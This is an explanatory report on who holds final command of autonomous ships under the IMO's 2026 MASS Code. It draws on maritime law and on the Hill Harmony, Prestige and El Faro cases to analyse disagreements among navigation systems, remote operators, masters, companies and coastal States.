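# Who holds final command when autonomous agents and remote human supervisors disagree

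## Autonomous ships, remote control centres and the parties who can disagree

An autonomous ship's own systems do some of the work that a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course or running the engine. Some of these ships have nobody on board, and many keep a data link to a control centre on land, where people can watch or steer the ship. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for them, the non-mandatory Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code. Its drafters had to consider that the people and systems running a ship may be hundreds of kilometres apart and may choose different actions at the same moment, a problem that older maritime rules hardly addressed.

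Suppose a container ship is crossing a busy bay at dusk while a tanker approaches from its starboard side. The ship's navigation system begins a turn to starboard to pass behind the tanker. An operator ashore has noticed fishing boats where the turn will take the ship and wants to slow down instead. The international collision regulations allow either action. But a ship responds less to its rudder as it loses speed, so a few minutes of half turning and half slowing may be worse than either, and the master has to choose one.

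### Who the parties are

The master, usually called the captain, is the person in command of a ship. Maritime law gives the master overriding authority to decide on safety and pollution matters, even against the owner's wishes. The master of an autonomous ship may command it from land, and is then called a remote master. When IMO (2026) announced the Code, it stressed that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, on board or not.

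Two further parties, usually far from the ship, are the flag State and the Company. The flag State is the country that registers the ship. Its law governs the ship and the master, and its maritime administration issues the safety certificates or appoints someone to do so. Under the international safety management rules, the Company is the owner, manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. An outsider cannot always tell which firm that is. For the Japanese container ship Genbu, MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) names IKOUS Corporation as the manager and Suzuyo Marine as the firm that conducts operations.

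The remaining parties are new. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, and a remote operator as a qualified person who does that work. It also defines an autonomous navigation system as one that can navigate the ship, under specified conditions, without human intervention. An automated ship is a MASS only if, for functions the crew on board would otherwise handle, its technology determines what to do without a human or lets people operate the ship from elsewhere.

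The centre need not belong to the Company, because the IMO text allows for a separate management company for remote operations, with its own safety management system and certificates. The text also allows for one centre to run several ships, in which case each ship's flag administration should approve the centre's watchkeeping plan. So the operator who wants to slow down may work for a different employer from the master, and may be overseeing ships registered in two or three countries at the same time. The Company should set out in writing how tasks are divided among itself, the centre and the ship.

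A similar set of parties has begun to appear in software outside shipping. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. Its supervisor is the human whose job is to watch it and to stop or redirect it. The IMO uses "agent" more broadly, for any human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, so the master, the remote operator and the navigation system all count as agents.

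### Ships and control centres at work in 2026

The autonomous ship Genbu is almost 135 metres long and measures 5,689 gross tons. It has served a regular commercial route linking Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo since 30 January 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The foundation, the charity that finances Japan's autonomous ship programme, MEGURI2040, rates the ship "Level 4-equivalent", a term borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars. The automation covers both the bridge and the engine department, and The Nippon Foundation (2026) counts docking and undocking among the hardest automated tasks.

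Under the Japanese inspection rules, ships in the programme still carry a crew, although the programme uses the phrase "fully autonomous". The shipping line NYK (2026) explains that a vessel that passes the first inspection, at the design stage, becomes an "initial-stage autonomous ship", on which humans must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the second inspection, it may sail as an autonomous ship with its crew but without the system's developers on board. The operator of Olympia Dream Seto, a passenger ferry in the same programme, planned to make full use of the autonomous functions only once its crew knew the system better, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

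Two shore centres, one fixed and one mobile, support the programme's four ships in commercial operation, and The Nippon Foundation says both can serve several ships at once. The fixed centre opened in July 2024 at the headquarters of Furuno Electric, an electronics maker in Nishinomiya, according to the foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. The foundation calls the centres' work "remote navigation support". That sounds more like advice than command, but the phrase doesn't establish who decides when the centre and the crew read the same radar differently.

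Norway has gone further in removing crews from ships. In July 2026, Krogness described two Norwegian vessels in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Marit is an all-electric ship designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. While it awaited final approval, it still carried two people who could take control if necessary. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, has nobody on board, and people operate it remotely.

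The next step is to let one shore crew look after several ships. Krogness describes such an arrangement from a research project called SEAMLESS, in which the crew's screens show only the most critical information until a ship has a problem. The system then alerts the crew and switches the screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, responsibility passes to another shore crew. A master may then disagree with an operator who took over the ship two minutes earlier.

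Large ocean-going ships are likely to start more modestly. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the classification society ABS, a shipping company, a shipbuilder and a maker of navigation systems have agreed to a concept study of an ore carrier whose bridge would be empty in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage. No ship yet operates under the concept, but the partners expect it to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. If they are right, many early disagreements will be between a navigation system and a master who is aboard but away from the bridge.

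### How the MASS Code came about, and what it covers

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee took up the subject in 2017. It first ran a regulatory scoping exercise, which lasted until 2021 and reviewed existing treaties to find rules that would obstruct ships with few or no people on board, or would not fit them. A joint working group of the safety, legal and facilitation committees then met from 2022 to work on questions that no single committee could settle, including the role of the master. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its 111th session, from 13 to 22 May 2026.

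The resolution invites governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026. The Code is explicitly non-mandatory, and its provisions use "should". The binding treaties, above all the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), continue to apply alongside it. The drafters wrote the Code with a later change to mandatory status in mind.

The IMO Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, and to their remote operations centres, where the flag administration finds compliance with the other instruments impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships, government ships on non-commercial service, high-speed cargo craft and passenger ships such as Olympia Dream Seto. SOLAS also generally covers only international voyages and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. Genbu trades between Japanese ports, Marit crosses a Norwegian fjord, and Reach Remote 1 is far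 too small, although the resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The best-known autonomous ships of 2026 therefore sail mainly on national approvals. They show what the technology and its crews can do, but they are not yet evidence of how the Code works. The ore carrier in the ABS study is much closer to the kind of ship the Code was written for.

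That evidence is supposed to come from an experience-building phase, a period in which governments and industry use the voluntary Code and report what happens. The road map that IMO published runs as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Committee starts work on a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on a mandatory code, drawing on that experience |
| By 1 July 2030 | Planned adoption of the mandatory code |
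| 1 January 2032 | Planned entry into force |

The dates for the binding code may change. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought 2030 and 2032 unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, and said it might have to revisit the date. MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* gives the timetable set at the committee's 109th session, and the committee adopted the voluntary Code in the month planned. But its first road map, from 2022, had a binding code in force by January 2028, four years earlier than the current plan.

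The committee's next session, MSC 112, has yet to take place. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. Much of the work is unfinished. In May the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework for the experience-building phase, and under the draft terms of reference in the IMO report, the group must now also design a reporting template and a data repository. Some of the postponed work bears directly on command. The committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on how a master delegates tasks and duties, and it moved a Saudi proposal on the interaction of humans and automation into the experience-building phase.

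### Five kinds of disagreement and three questions

Disagreements over the conduct of an autonomous ship fall into five kinds.

1. System against operator. The navigation system turns to starboard and the remote operator wants to slow down.
2. Operator against master. The master has decided on the turn, and the operator, who still has the fishing boats on the screen, thinks the decision wrong.
3. People on board against people ashore. Two crew members on deck see a kayak that the shore cameras do not show. The master may be in either place, so this is a quarrel about who sees better as much as about rank.
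4. Company against master. The Company wants the cargo in Tokyo by morning and the master wants to wait for the fog to lift.
5. Outside authority against master. A port or a coastal State orders the ship to stay out of the sheltered water that the master wants to reach.

One incident can involve several of these disagreements within a few minutes. The case in the bay starts as a disagreement between the system and the operator, and becomes one between the operator and the master as soon as the master sides with the system.

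For any of the five, it helps to ask separately who may decide, who can physically act, and who is accountable afterwards. On an ordinary ship, the answer to all three is usually the master, who has the authority, stands within reach of the controls or of the officer using them, and is the first person an investigator will want to question. With distance and automation, the answers can differ. Suppose the master of the container ship is ashore, decides to slow down after all, and loses the data link at that moment. The master still has the authority to decide but can no longer act, while the navigation system can act and continues the turn. If the ship then runs down a fishing boat, the fisherman's family may try to hold the master, the Company, the firm that runs the control centre or the maker of the system responsible.

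The Code assigns no liability among them. According to the IMO report, one government raised the importance of liability during the May session, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships, and linked the point to the Preamble. The Preamble the committee adopted does not mention liability.

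## Why a ship's master has the last word

For most of the history of seafaring, nobody on land could dispute a master's decision until the ship came home. Radio and satellites now let an owner call the bridge at any hour. Maritime treaties still leave safety decisions to the master, through several provisions that guard against interference by different people.

### What the treaties provide

The central provision is regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS, the safety convention. As reproduced in the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation*, it bars the owner, the charterer, the Company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master, in "professional judgement", thinks necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. (A charterer hires the ship and often gains more than the owner from a fast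 voyage.) The regulation covers carrying out a decision as well as taking it, so a Company would breach it by letting the master decide to anchor and then telling the engine room to keep going.

An earlier version of the rule, applied to British ships by *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, covered only decisions necessary for "the safe navigation of the ship". The present wording came into force on 1 July 2006 as part of a package on rescue at sea, according to *Regulations concerning the rescue of persons in distress at sea* from the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of shipowners. The change from "navigation" to "life at sea" matters because a master who turns back for a sinking boat does nothing for the safe navigation of their own ship and may put it at some risk.

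Regulation 8 of chapter XI-2 extends the protection to security. Governments adopted it in December 2002 as part of a set of measures against terrorism, and the text is in IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002). It again bars the Company, the charterer and anyone else from constraining the master. The master may turn away people or containers, but not officials whom a government has duly authorised. Safety and security rules can conflict. For example, locked doors that keep intruders out of the accommodation may trap the crew in a fire. The master must then put safety first and may improvise temporary security measures. The master must at once inform the flag administration and, where appropriate, the government of the port, but need not wait for an answer before acting. The administration must then resolve the conflict and make a repetition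 less likely.

Under paragraph 5.2 of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, the Company should write the master's overriding authority into its safety management system, along with the master's responsibility for using it and for asking the Company for help. A shore manager therefore can't cite the Company's manual to deny that authority. According to the inspection website shipinspection.eu, the authority applies in normal circumstances as well as emergencies. The ISM Code uses "should", as the MASS Code does, but chapter IX of SOLAS makes the ISM Code mandatory.

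Rule 2 of the collision regulations allows a master to depart from the other rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. Following the rules does not excuse an owner, master or crew who neglected a precaution that ordinary seamanship required, so a master who keeps rigidly to the right of way and hits a ship that could not manoeuvre cannot use the wording of the rules as a defence.

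Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag State to exercise jurisdiction over each ship and its master, and to ensure that a master and officers with appropriate qualifications are in charge. It does not itself protect the master against anyone, but without it there might be no master for the other provisions to protect.

### A charterer's route and a coastal State's order

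"Professional judgement" could mean almost anything the master prefers, so English courts had to set a limit in the case of the Hill Harmony, a bulk carrier. Its charterers twice ordered it to sail from Vancouver to Japan by the great circle, the shorter northern route. Both times the master took a more southerly course to avoid heavy weather, as the Law Gazette reported. According to the law journal article *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, this made the first voyage about 7.7 days longer. A later article in the same journal, *The Hill Harmony*, dates the voyages to early 1994 and the following spring.

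Arbitrators found for the charterers. Two courts then found for the owners, who argued that choosing a route is navigation and so belongs to the master. In December 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest English court, restored the arbitrators' award. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) gives extracts from the judgment, in which Lord Hobhouse said that the choice of an ocean route was normally part of the ship's "employment", meaning the commercial use that the charterer pays for and may direct. Some 360 vessels had taken the northern route within three months, and the arbitrators had found no rational justification for avoiding it. Lord Hobhouse added that ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather, and that preferring calm water was not a good reason to take another route.

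The House of Lords left decisions about safety with the master. According to Lord Hobhouse, a master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations must refuse it. The UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony* explains that masters may still change course for safety, refuse to enter a port they consider unsafe, and leave one that becomes unsafe.

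The Hill Harmony's master sailed his own route twice and nobody physically stopped him, but the owners lost the dispute over money six years later. A master therefore has the last word on what the ship does at the time, though a tribunal can later find the decision unreasonable.

The prospect of such a tribunal may already restrict a master to some extent. *Guidance notes for videos*, from the International Group of P&I Clubs (the association of shipowners' mutual insurers), acknowledges that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions, and it encourages managers ashore to promise them support in advance. But the Hill Harmony ruling gives masters little more to fear if tribunals read it as written. The arbitrators asked whether the master had a rational ground for his choice, not whether the feared storm arrived, and they found that he had none.

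A coastal State can put more pressure on a master than a charterer can. On 13 November 2002 the tanker Prestige, carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, damaged its hull in a storm off Galicia and listed severely. Helicopters lifted off most of the crew. The master, Apostolos Mangouras, stayed with two officers and flooded tanks on the opposite side to bring the ship nearly upright. Spain ordered the ship towed away from the coast, which Mangouras was slow to accept. He and the salvors wanted to take it to sheltered water, where another ship could have taken off the oil, but Spain refused. The Prestige broke in two and sank far offshore on 19 November, and its oil fouled the coast from Galicia to France.

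Both sides had some legal support. SOLAS already contained a forerunner of regulation 34-1, which banned interference by "any other person". But article 221 of the law of the sea convention preserves a coastal State's right to take proportionate measures against pollution after a casualty, and no treaty obliged Spain to let a damaged tanker in. In 2013 a court in A Coruña convicted Mangouras of serious disobedience over the delayed tow, and considered Spain's decision to send the ship away debatable but prudent. In 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court convicted him of a reckless offence against the environment and sentenced him to two years in prison. It convicted him partly because he had put to sea in a ship in poor condition, so the ruling doesn't settle who was right about the shelter.

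The dispute shows where the master's authority stops. Mangouras could decide what to do with his ballast tanks, but it was up to Spain which waters the ship might enter. Under the 2002 security rules in the IMO text, a master may likewise decline to answer a port's questions before arrival, on the understanding that the port may then deny entry. Under the IMO's 2003 guidelines on places of refuge, issued after the Prestige sank, governments should weigh each request but are not obliged to grant it.

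### El Faro and the master who was wrong

The provisions that protect a master from owners and charterers do not protect the crew from the master's mistakes. The US cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 29 September 2015, with Tropical Storm Joaquin to the south-east. It sank on 1 October near the centre of Joaquin, by then a major hurricane, and all 33 people aboard died. A Navy ship recovered the bridge recording from more than 15,000 feet of water. *Examination of Reports on the El Faro Marine Casualty* (Weener, 2018), testimony to Congress for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, recounts the last night almost hour by hour.

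The captain of the *El Faro* left the bridge at about 8.20 in the evening. At 11.05 the third mate telephoned him about a new hurricane advisory, and eight minutes later called again to suggest diverting south, because at 4 in the morning the ship would be 22 miles from the storm's centre. The captain kept the course. At 1.20 the second mate, who now had the watch, also proposed turning south. The captain told her to "run it", meaning to continue on the planned route, according to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a digest of the investigation. He returned to the bridge at 4.09.

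The captain's officers had more recent weather information than he did. Text advisories reached the bridge terminal with little delay, but he relied on a graphical weather program whose files went only to his e-mail address and typically showed the storm as it had been six hours earlier. At 4.45 he opened a file that matched an advisory the bridge had received almost twelve hours before. He thought the ship was on the less dangerous "back side" of the storm. About an hour and a half later the engine stopped, and the wind and waves pushed the ship sideways.

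The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the captain's failure to avoid the hurricane, his use of old weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. It also blamed poor bridge resource management, a way of working in which junior officers learn to challenge a superior and superiors learn to listen. Weener told Congress that everyone on the bridge team except the captain had completed the training in 2013. The officers still deferred to him. The NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) found that his awareness of the situation "might have been improved" if they had stated their concerns more assertively. The board was right to be cautious, because two officers had each proposed a specific change of course and he had turned both down without leaving his cabin.

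Staff ashore did little to challenge the master either. The ship's operator, TOTE Services, did not track El Faro's position relative to the storm, and an executive told investigators that nobody in the company "formally provides oversight for nautical". In the US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the head of the service wrote that a master's authority does not absolve a company of its obligation under the ISM Code to support the master. TOTE had once helped its masters plan for storms but had deliberately stopped.

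The captain does not seem to have treated his authority as absolute. A month earlier he had avoided another storm by taking a longer route, the Old Bahama Channel. According to the NTSB digest, on this voyage he asked the office for permission to use it on the return trip, though not on the way out. Under SOLAS he needed nobody's permission if safety required the detour. The board found no direct evidence that the company had pressed him about the schedule, but considered that "inherent pressure" could have influenced him.

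The power to overrule the captain from ashore would have made no difference that night, because nobody ashore was watching. The board held that he should have gone back to the bridge after his mates called, which suggests a smaller remedy. If captains had a duty to return to the bridge when two officers object, his command would have remained intact and he would have had the current advisory in front of him with several hours to spare.

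### The pilot, who knows the water better

El Faro's mates were junior to the captain, but a harbour pilot comes from outside the crew and usually knows more than the master about navigating the harbour. Most large ports require big ships to take one.

1. The pilot comes out by launch, climbs aboard before the difficult water begins and goes to the bridge.
2. The master explains the ship's draught, its engines and any quirks in its steering. The pilot explains the route, the currents, the tugs and the berth, and they agree on a plan.
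3. The pilot takes the "conduct" of the ship, giving the helm and engine orders that the crew carry out.
4. The ship's officers keep checking its position. Under the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (the STCW Code), a watch officer who doubts the pilot's intentions must ask. If the doubt remains, the officer must call the master and take whatever action is necessary before the master arrives.
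5. The master can take the conduct back at any point, and otherwise resumes it when the pilot leaves.

The master keeps command while a pilot is aboard. Under the STCW Code, a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the watch officer of their duties for the safety of the ship. The master may therefore overrule the pilot, who directs the ship's movements.

It is hard for a master to know when to overrule a pilot. Interfering without good cause may create the accident, and courts have faulted masters for that as well as for standing by while a pilot made a plain mistake. In narrow water, a master may have only a minute or two between suspecting a mistake and running aground. In November 2007, the container ship Cosco Busan hit a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in fog while a pilot was directing it. The NTSB found that prescription drugs had impaired the pilot's thinking,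 and also cited the master's ineffective oversight. The master had full legal power to intervene, but he didn't know the bay well enough to see in time that the pilot had lost his way.

The Panama Canal is the well-known exception. Under the canal authority's navigation regulations, the pilot assigned to a vessel controls its navigation and movement, while the master or a qualified representative must stay on the bridge and tell the pilot how the ship handles. The Suez Canal keeps the ordinary rule, under which the pilot advises and the master remains responsible. Both canals are narrow, and a single ship can block either, so geography does not determine which rule a canal uses. Panama's arrangement shows that someone other than the master can control a ship's navigation, at least on a short fixed route where a single authority trains the pilots, runs the locks and monitors every transit.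 The arrangement would be much harder to defend on the open ocean.

### The reasons for the rule, and which survive ashore

Being aboard helps a master decide when it gives access to the evidence that matters for the particular decision, and the master often has to go to the bridge to get it. The usual case for the master's authority is that the master feels how the ship moves, hears the engine labour and sees what is in the water. As a general claim this is weaker than it sounds, because other people may know more. El Faro's captain was on the ship but knew less about the storm than the mates one telephone call away. The charterers of the Hill Harmony could point to hundreds of safe northern crossings, and the pilot knows the harbour better than any visiting master.

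A remote master keeps part of this advantage in knowledge. A control centre may well have better forecasts than a ship at sea, and colleagues who can study them. But its staff can't feel the deck move, hear unexpected noises, or see anything outside the cameras' view. If the data link fails, they may lose all information from the ship at once. Knowledge therefore can't justify a remote master's authority in general. Whether it does in a particular case depends on what the master's screens show compared with what others can see.

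The reason most closely tied to the ship is that the master shares its danger. In *MASS*, an article in the Nautical Institute's magazine written while the IMO was still drafting its code, Elsayed argues that the wish to stay alive makes people at sea careful. He points to masters who break off an offshore job or refuse to leave port in bad weather, and warns that this safeguard weakens or disappears on a ship without a crew. The argument is plausible, but he offers no accident figures and calls for more research. El Faro counts partly against it, because fear makes people careful only about dangers they have noticed. The captain had as much to lose as anyone aboard, but he sailed on because he was mistaken about where the storm was.

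A master who commands from an office loses this motive for caution. The loss may be tolerable if no one is aboard, since the master's caution then has to protect only people elsewhere, the sea and the cargo. It is harder to accept when a crew is aboard, because someone in no danger decides how much danger the crew will face. Elsayed would require a master on board any ship that carries people, unless the coastal and flag States expressly exempt it. El Faro is not enough to refute him, because one captain's mistake is weak evidence of how often fear keeps other masters in port.

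The argument from the master's licence applies more easily to a supervisor ashore. The International Group of P&I Clubs bases the SOLAS rule on what the licence represents, which is that masters are experts and should be trusted with difficult decisions. A flag State can use article 94, and the certificates it requires, to insist on a qualified person wherever that person works. But a licence shows only what its holder could do when examined. El Faro's captain was exempt from training in advanced meteorology, and the NTSB thought that training might have led him to act differently. A certificate earned on ships' bridges is also weaker evidence of skill at remote supervision.

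A master working ashore can also be punished. According to Claims Journal's *Coast Guard Report Points to Captain Errors* (2017), the US Coast Guard would have tried to revoke the El Faro captain's licence had he survived. A master in an office is likely to survive an accident and should be easier to find, although the control centre may be outside the flag State. But punishment is a circular reason for the master's authority, because the law could punish whoever held the power to decide, whether a pilot, a manager or a charterer. It supports giving authority and accountability to the same person, but doesn't establish who that should be. Too much punishment also makes masters timid, or encourages them to ask for permission they don't need.

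Isolation was once the strongest reason to give a ship's master the last word, because a master who waited for instructions would have waited for months. A working satellite link almost removes that reason, and also makes it possible for a master to command the ship remotely. If the link fails, the remote master cannot reach the ship, and isolation becomes a reason to give the last word to whoever or whatever is still aboard.

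The cases provide two further reasons, and both still apply when the master is ashore. The first is that someone has to decide while there is still time to act. The container ship in the bay can turn or slow down, and promptly choosing either is better than an argument between the master and the operator. This requires a single decision-maker, known in advance, who could equally well be a master ashore, a master aboard or a canal pilot, provided the orders reach the ship.

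The other is independence from people who gain by taking risks. Regulation 34-1 begins its list with the owner and the charterer, who profit from speed but don't face the danger aboard. A master at sea has at least some distance from them. A remote master may work in the Company's building, or for a contractor that wants its contract renewed, and a manager worried about the schedule can walk over to the master's desk. The ban on interference therefore matters more for a remote master than for one at sea.

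## How the IMO's code assigns command of an autonomous ship

The MASS Code keeps the office of master but allows the master to work ashore. Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary. A mode of operation specifies who or what runs the ship's functions, with or without people aboard. For example, a ship that crosses an ocean under its navigation system and then enters port with a remote operator steering should have a human master throughout.

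Governments had agreed on this principle three years before they adopted the Code. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, a summary of an April 2023 meeting, lists it first among the points that the joint group of three IMO committees agreed on. The principle rules out a computer as master, so although one program may still supervise another, a person should be in command of both.

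### Where the master should be

The other main command rules are in chapter 14, on manning. Paragraph 14.2.1.10 makes the master responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times. Paragraph 14.2.1.11 allows the master to be on board or at a remote operations centre, but under 14.2.1.12 the master should be on board if crew or anyone else is. Remote operators may still help to run a crewed ship.

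The industry association One Sea challenged this rule in June 2025, but the Maritime Safety Committee did not support the challenge, according to IMO's draft report of that session. Some delegates recalled that the committee had agreed a year earlier that the master must be aboard to keep people safe and to exercise overriding authority. Others thought the rule would probably limit the kinds of autonomous ship that could be tried out. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the committee reaffirmed the rule when it finalised the text in May 2026.

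The rule restores one of the old reasons for the master's authority, because nobody in an office decides how much danger a crew will face. It is also very broad, since a harbour pilot counts as a person on board, and so does a technician who boards an empty ship at anchor for an hour to replace a radar part. Read literally, the rule calls for a master aboard in both cases, and the text makes no exception for short visits. A flag administration can accept something looser because the Code is voluntary, but One Sea had a point, since the same sentence covers the technician's visit and a month at sea with a crew of twenty.

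### One master at a time

Paragraph 14.2.1.13 allows several masters to be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but under 14.2.1.14 only one should be responsible at any given time. "At all times" in paragraph 14.2.1.10 therefore refers to the office of master. It doesn't require one person to stay awake throughout the voyage, and on ordinary ships the master sleeps while an officer keeps the watch.

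A remote master can also go home at the end of a shift. If a master may only be on the ship or in the control centre, someone else has to take command before the master leaves, so command would change hands two or three times a day. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a warning that such frequent changes could make it hard for any master to discharge the authority and responsibility of the office, although ferries commonly change masters in this way. Ferries cross the same water every day, however, while the remote master of an ocean-going ship may take over eight hours after a colleague made a decision about a storm, and think that decision wrong. Under the Code, the new master may reverse it, having had enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

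The joint group also agreed in 2023 that a single control centre must be responsible for a ship at any one time, according to IMO's news report of the meeting. The adopted Code contains a narrower provision, that nobody should be able to exercise control from several locations at once. It also allows the master to be at "a" centre, without specifying that it must be the one operating the ship. On the wording alone, the master could be in one city and the operator at the controls in another.

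### Responsible, and with what authority?

The command rules in chapter 14 give the master responsibility but don't state outright that the master's decision prevails over everyone else's. An earlier draft did, by giving the master "ultimate responsibility and authority over any operational decisions" within a clear chain of command. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) proposed the shorter wording that later became paragraph 14.2.1.10, giving clarity as its only reason. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and three organisations that represent seafarers or shipmasters co-sponsored the draft. They are unlikely to have wanted to weaken the master's authority, so the change was probably meant to tidy the text. Even so, readers now have to piece that authority together from other provisions.

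A second, more important deletion removed a sentence that gave the crew on board overriding authority over remote operators on the safety of people aboard and of operations. The sentence had been in square brackets, which IMO drafts use for wording not yet agreed. Germany and the co-sponsors objected to a blanket rule based on location, and thought it might confuse authority between ship and shore and compromise the master's authority. They preferred "clear lines of authority and responsibility" between the two groups, which paragraph 14.2.1.6 now recommends. They also wanted to stop remote operators from certifying the safety of work they could not judge from a distance, such as a rescue from an enclosed space. Under paragraph 14.2.2.2 of the adopted Code, remote operators should not be given any task that the flag administration has reserved for people on board.

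The co-sponsors' argument is reasonable if the master is always aboard, because the crew then has someone with them who outranks the operator. But a Company's manual could set clear lines in either direction. It could have the operator ashore direct the officer on the bridge, or the officer direct the operator, with the master above both, and either version would fully satisfy paragraph 14.2.1.6.

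The phrase "overriding authority" appears once in the Code, in paragraph 11.2.3.5, as one item in a list of things the Company's safety management system should take into account when providing for the safety and well-being of personnel. This mention alone would be a weak basis for that authority, which rests mainly on the binding rules described earlier, SOLAS regulation 34-1 and the ISM Code. Both continue to apply.

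Those rules probably protect a master ashore, but this is less certain than the Code's drafters seem to assume. In 2024 one delegation told the joint group that overriding authority, as the ISM Code expresses it, implied a master on board. The group did not adopt that view. It had already accepted that the master might be ashore, and, according to IMO, it agreed that nobody can delegate the master's overriding authority and responsibility. Regulation 34-1 protects "the master" without specifying a location, so the better reading is that it protects whoever holds that office, wherever they are. This is still an inference, because the governments that wrote the regulation were thinking of a master on a ship.

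### The five disagreements under the Code

The table applies these rules to the five kinds of disagreement. The second column gives what the Code recommends, the third what its provisions imply when read together, and the last what a Company or flag administration would have to decide for itself.

| Disagreement | What the Code provides | What follows by inference | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
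| System against operator | Operators responsible for managing the ship should be able to override the system | The operator's choice prevails over the system's | Whether the operator should ask the master first |
| Operator against master | One master is responsible for safe operation at all times | The master's decision prevails | What the operator may do until the master answers |
| People on board against people ashore | The master should be aboard if anyone else is | The master settles the matter from the ship | Who decides when the only people aboard are visitors or survivors |
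| Company against master | The safety management system should maintain the master's overriding authority | The protection applies to a master ashore | How to limit pressure from a manager in the same room |
| Outside authority against master | The ship has no privilege over conventional ships, and international law applies to it | Ports and coastal States keep their existing powers | Whether they may give orders to the control centre directly |

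In the bay, the operator who wants to slow down may override the system's turn. Under paragraph 18.2.4, operators should be able to take all the decisions that safe remote operation requires. If the master then orders the turn, the operator should carry it out. But the Code does not explicitly require the operator to obey, and it does not specify how long an operator may act on their own judgement while the master is on the telephone.

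Paragraph 14.1.2 allows a flag administration to apply the STCW Code's watchkeeping standards to the control centre, which can fill part of this gap. An operator who doubts the navigation system could then act before the master answers, just as a watch officer can already do when doubting a pilot. Under paragraph 14.1.3, the administration may also treat the centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge. According to IMO, one delegation objected to this in May 2026 because nobody yet had enough experience of how such centres perform.

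A navigation system may also calculate a better route around bad weather than the master's, but under paragraph 16.4.1.1 it should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The mates on El Faro likewise needed their captain's approval to change route. The system may steer within preset limits around the approved route, and it should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. To avoid a collision, however, it may have authority to turn by itself within seconds. The Code does not specify whether a long evasive manoeuvre eventually becomes a new voyage plan.

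The Code changes little for outside authorities. At the May 2026 session, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, and the adopted text does not remove that right. Controlling the Prestige from shore would not have improved its master's position. The Code classes ports, traffic services and pilots as "third parties" who engage with the ship or its control centre, and the centre should be able to communicate with them. A port can therefore send an order through the centre, but the Code leaves open whether the port should address it to the master or may simply tell the operator to stop.

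### The manager in the control room

Suppose the remote master of a cargo ship wants to wait for fog to lift, and the Company's operations manager walks over from a desk twenty metres away to ask why. Regulation 34-1 forbids interference, but it doesn't forbid the manager to ask repeatedly. An owner can telephone a master at sea just as often, but hanging up is easier than ending a conversation with someone who is there in person.

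The Code does not directly address pressure on the master from the Company's managers, though several provisions come close. Control centres should keep out unauthorised people, but the Company is likely to authorise its own managers. The safety management system should take account of "emotional pressure" on the people involved in operations, which is listed directly after the master's overriding authority. A Company could use this item to justify a rule that nobody discusses schedules with a master on duty, but it could also satisfy it with a leaflet on stress.

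The code may also leave gaps in the evidence available to investigators. They know what El Faro's captain told his mates because a recorder on the bridge captured their conversation. Under the IMO text, a control centre should store the data and information it uses, produces, sends or receives, taking into account the SOLAS requirements for ships' voyage recorders, but the provision does not mention conversation in the room. Unless the flag administration asks for microphones at the master's desk, a manager's remark there may go unrecorded, even though the master's resulting order to the ship is logged to the second.

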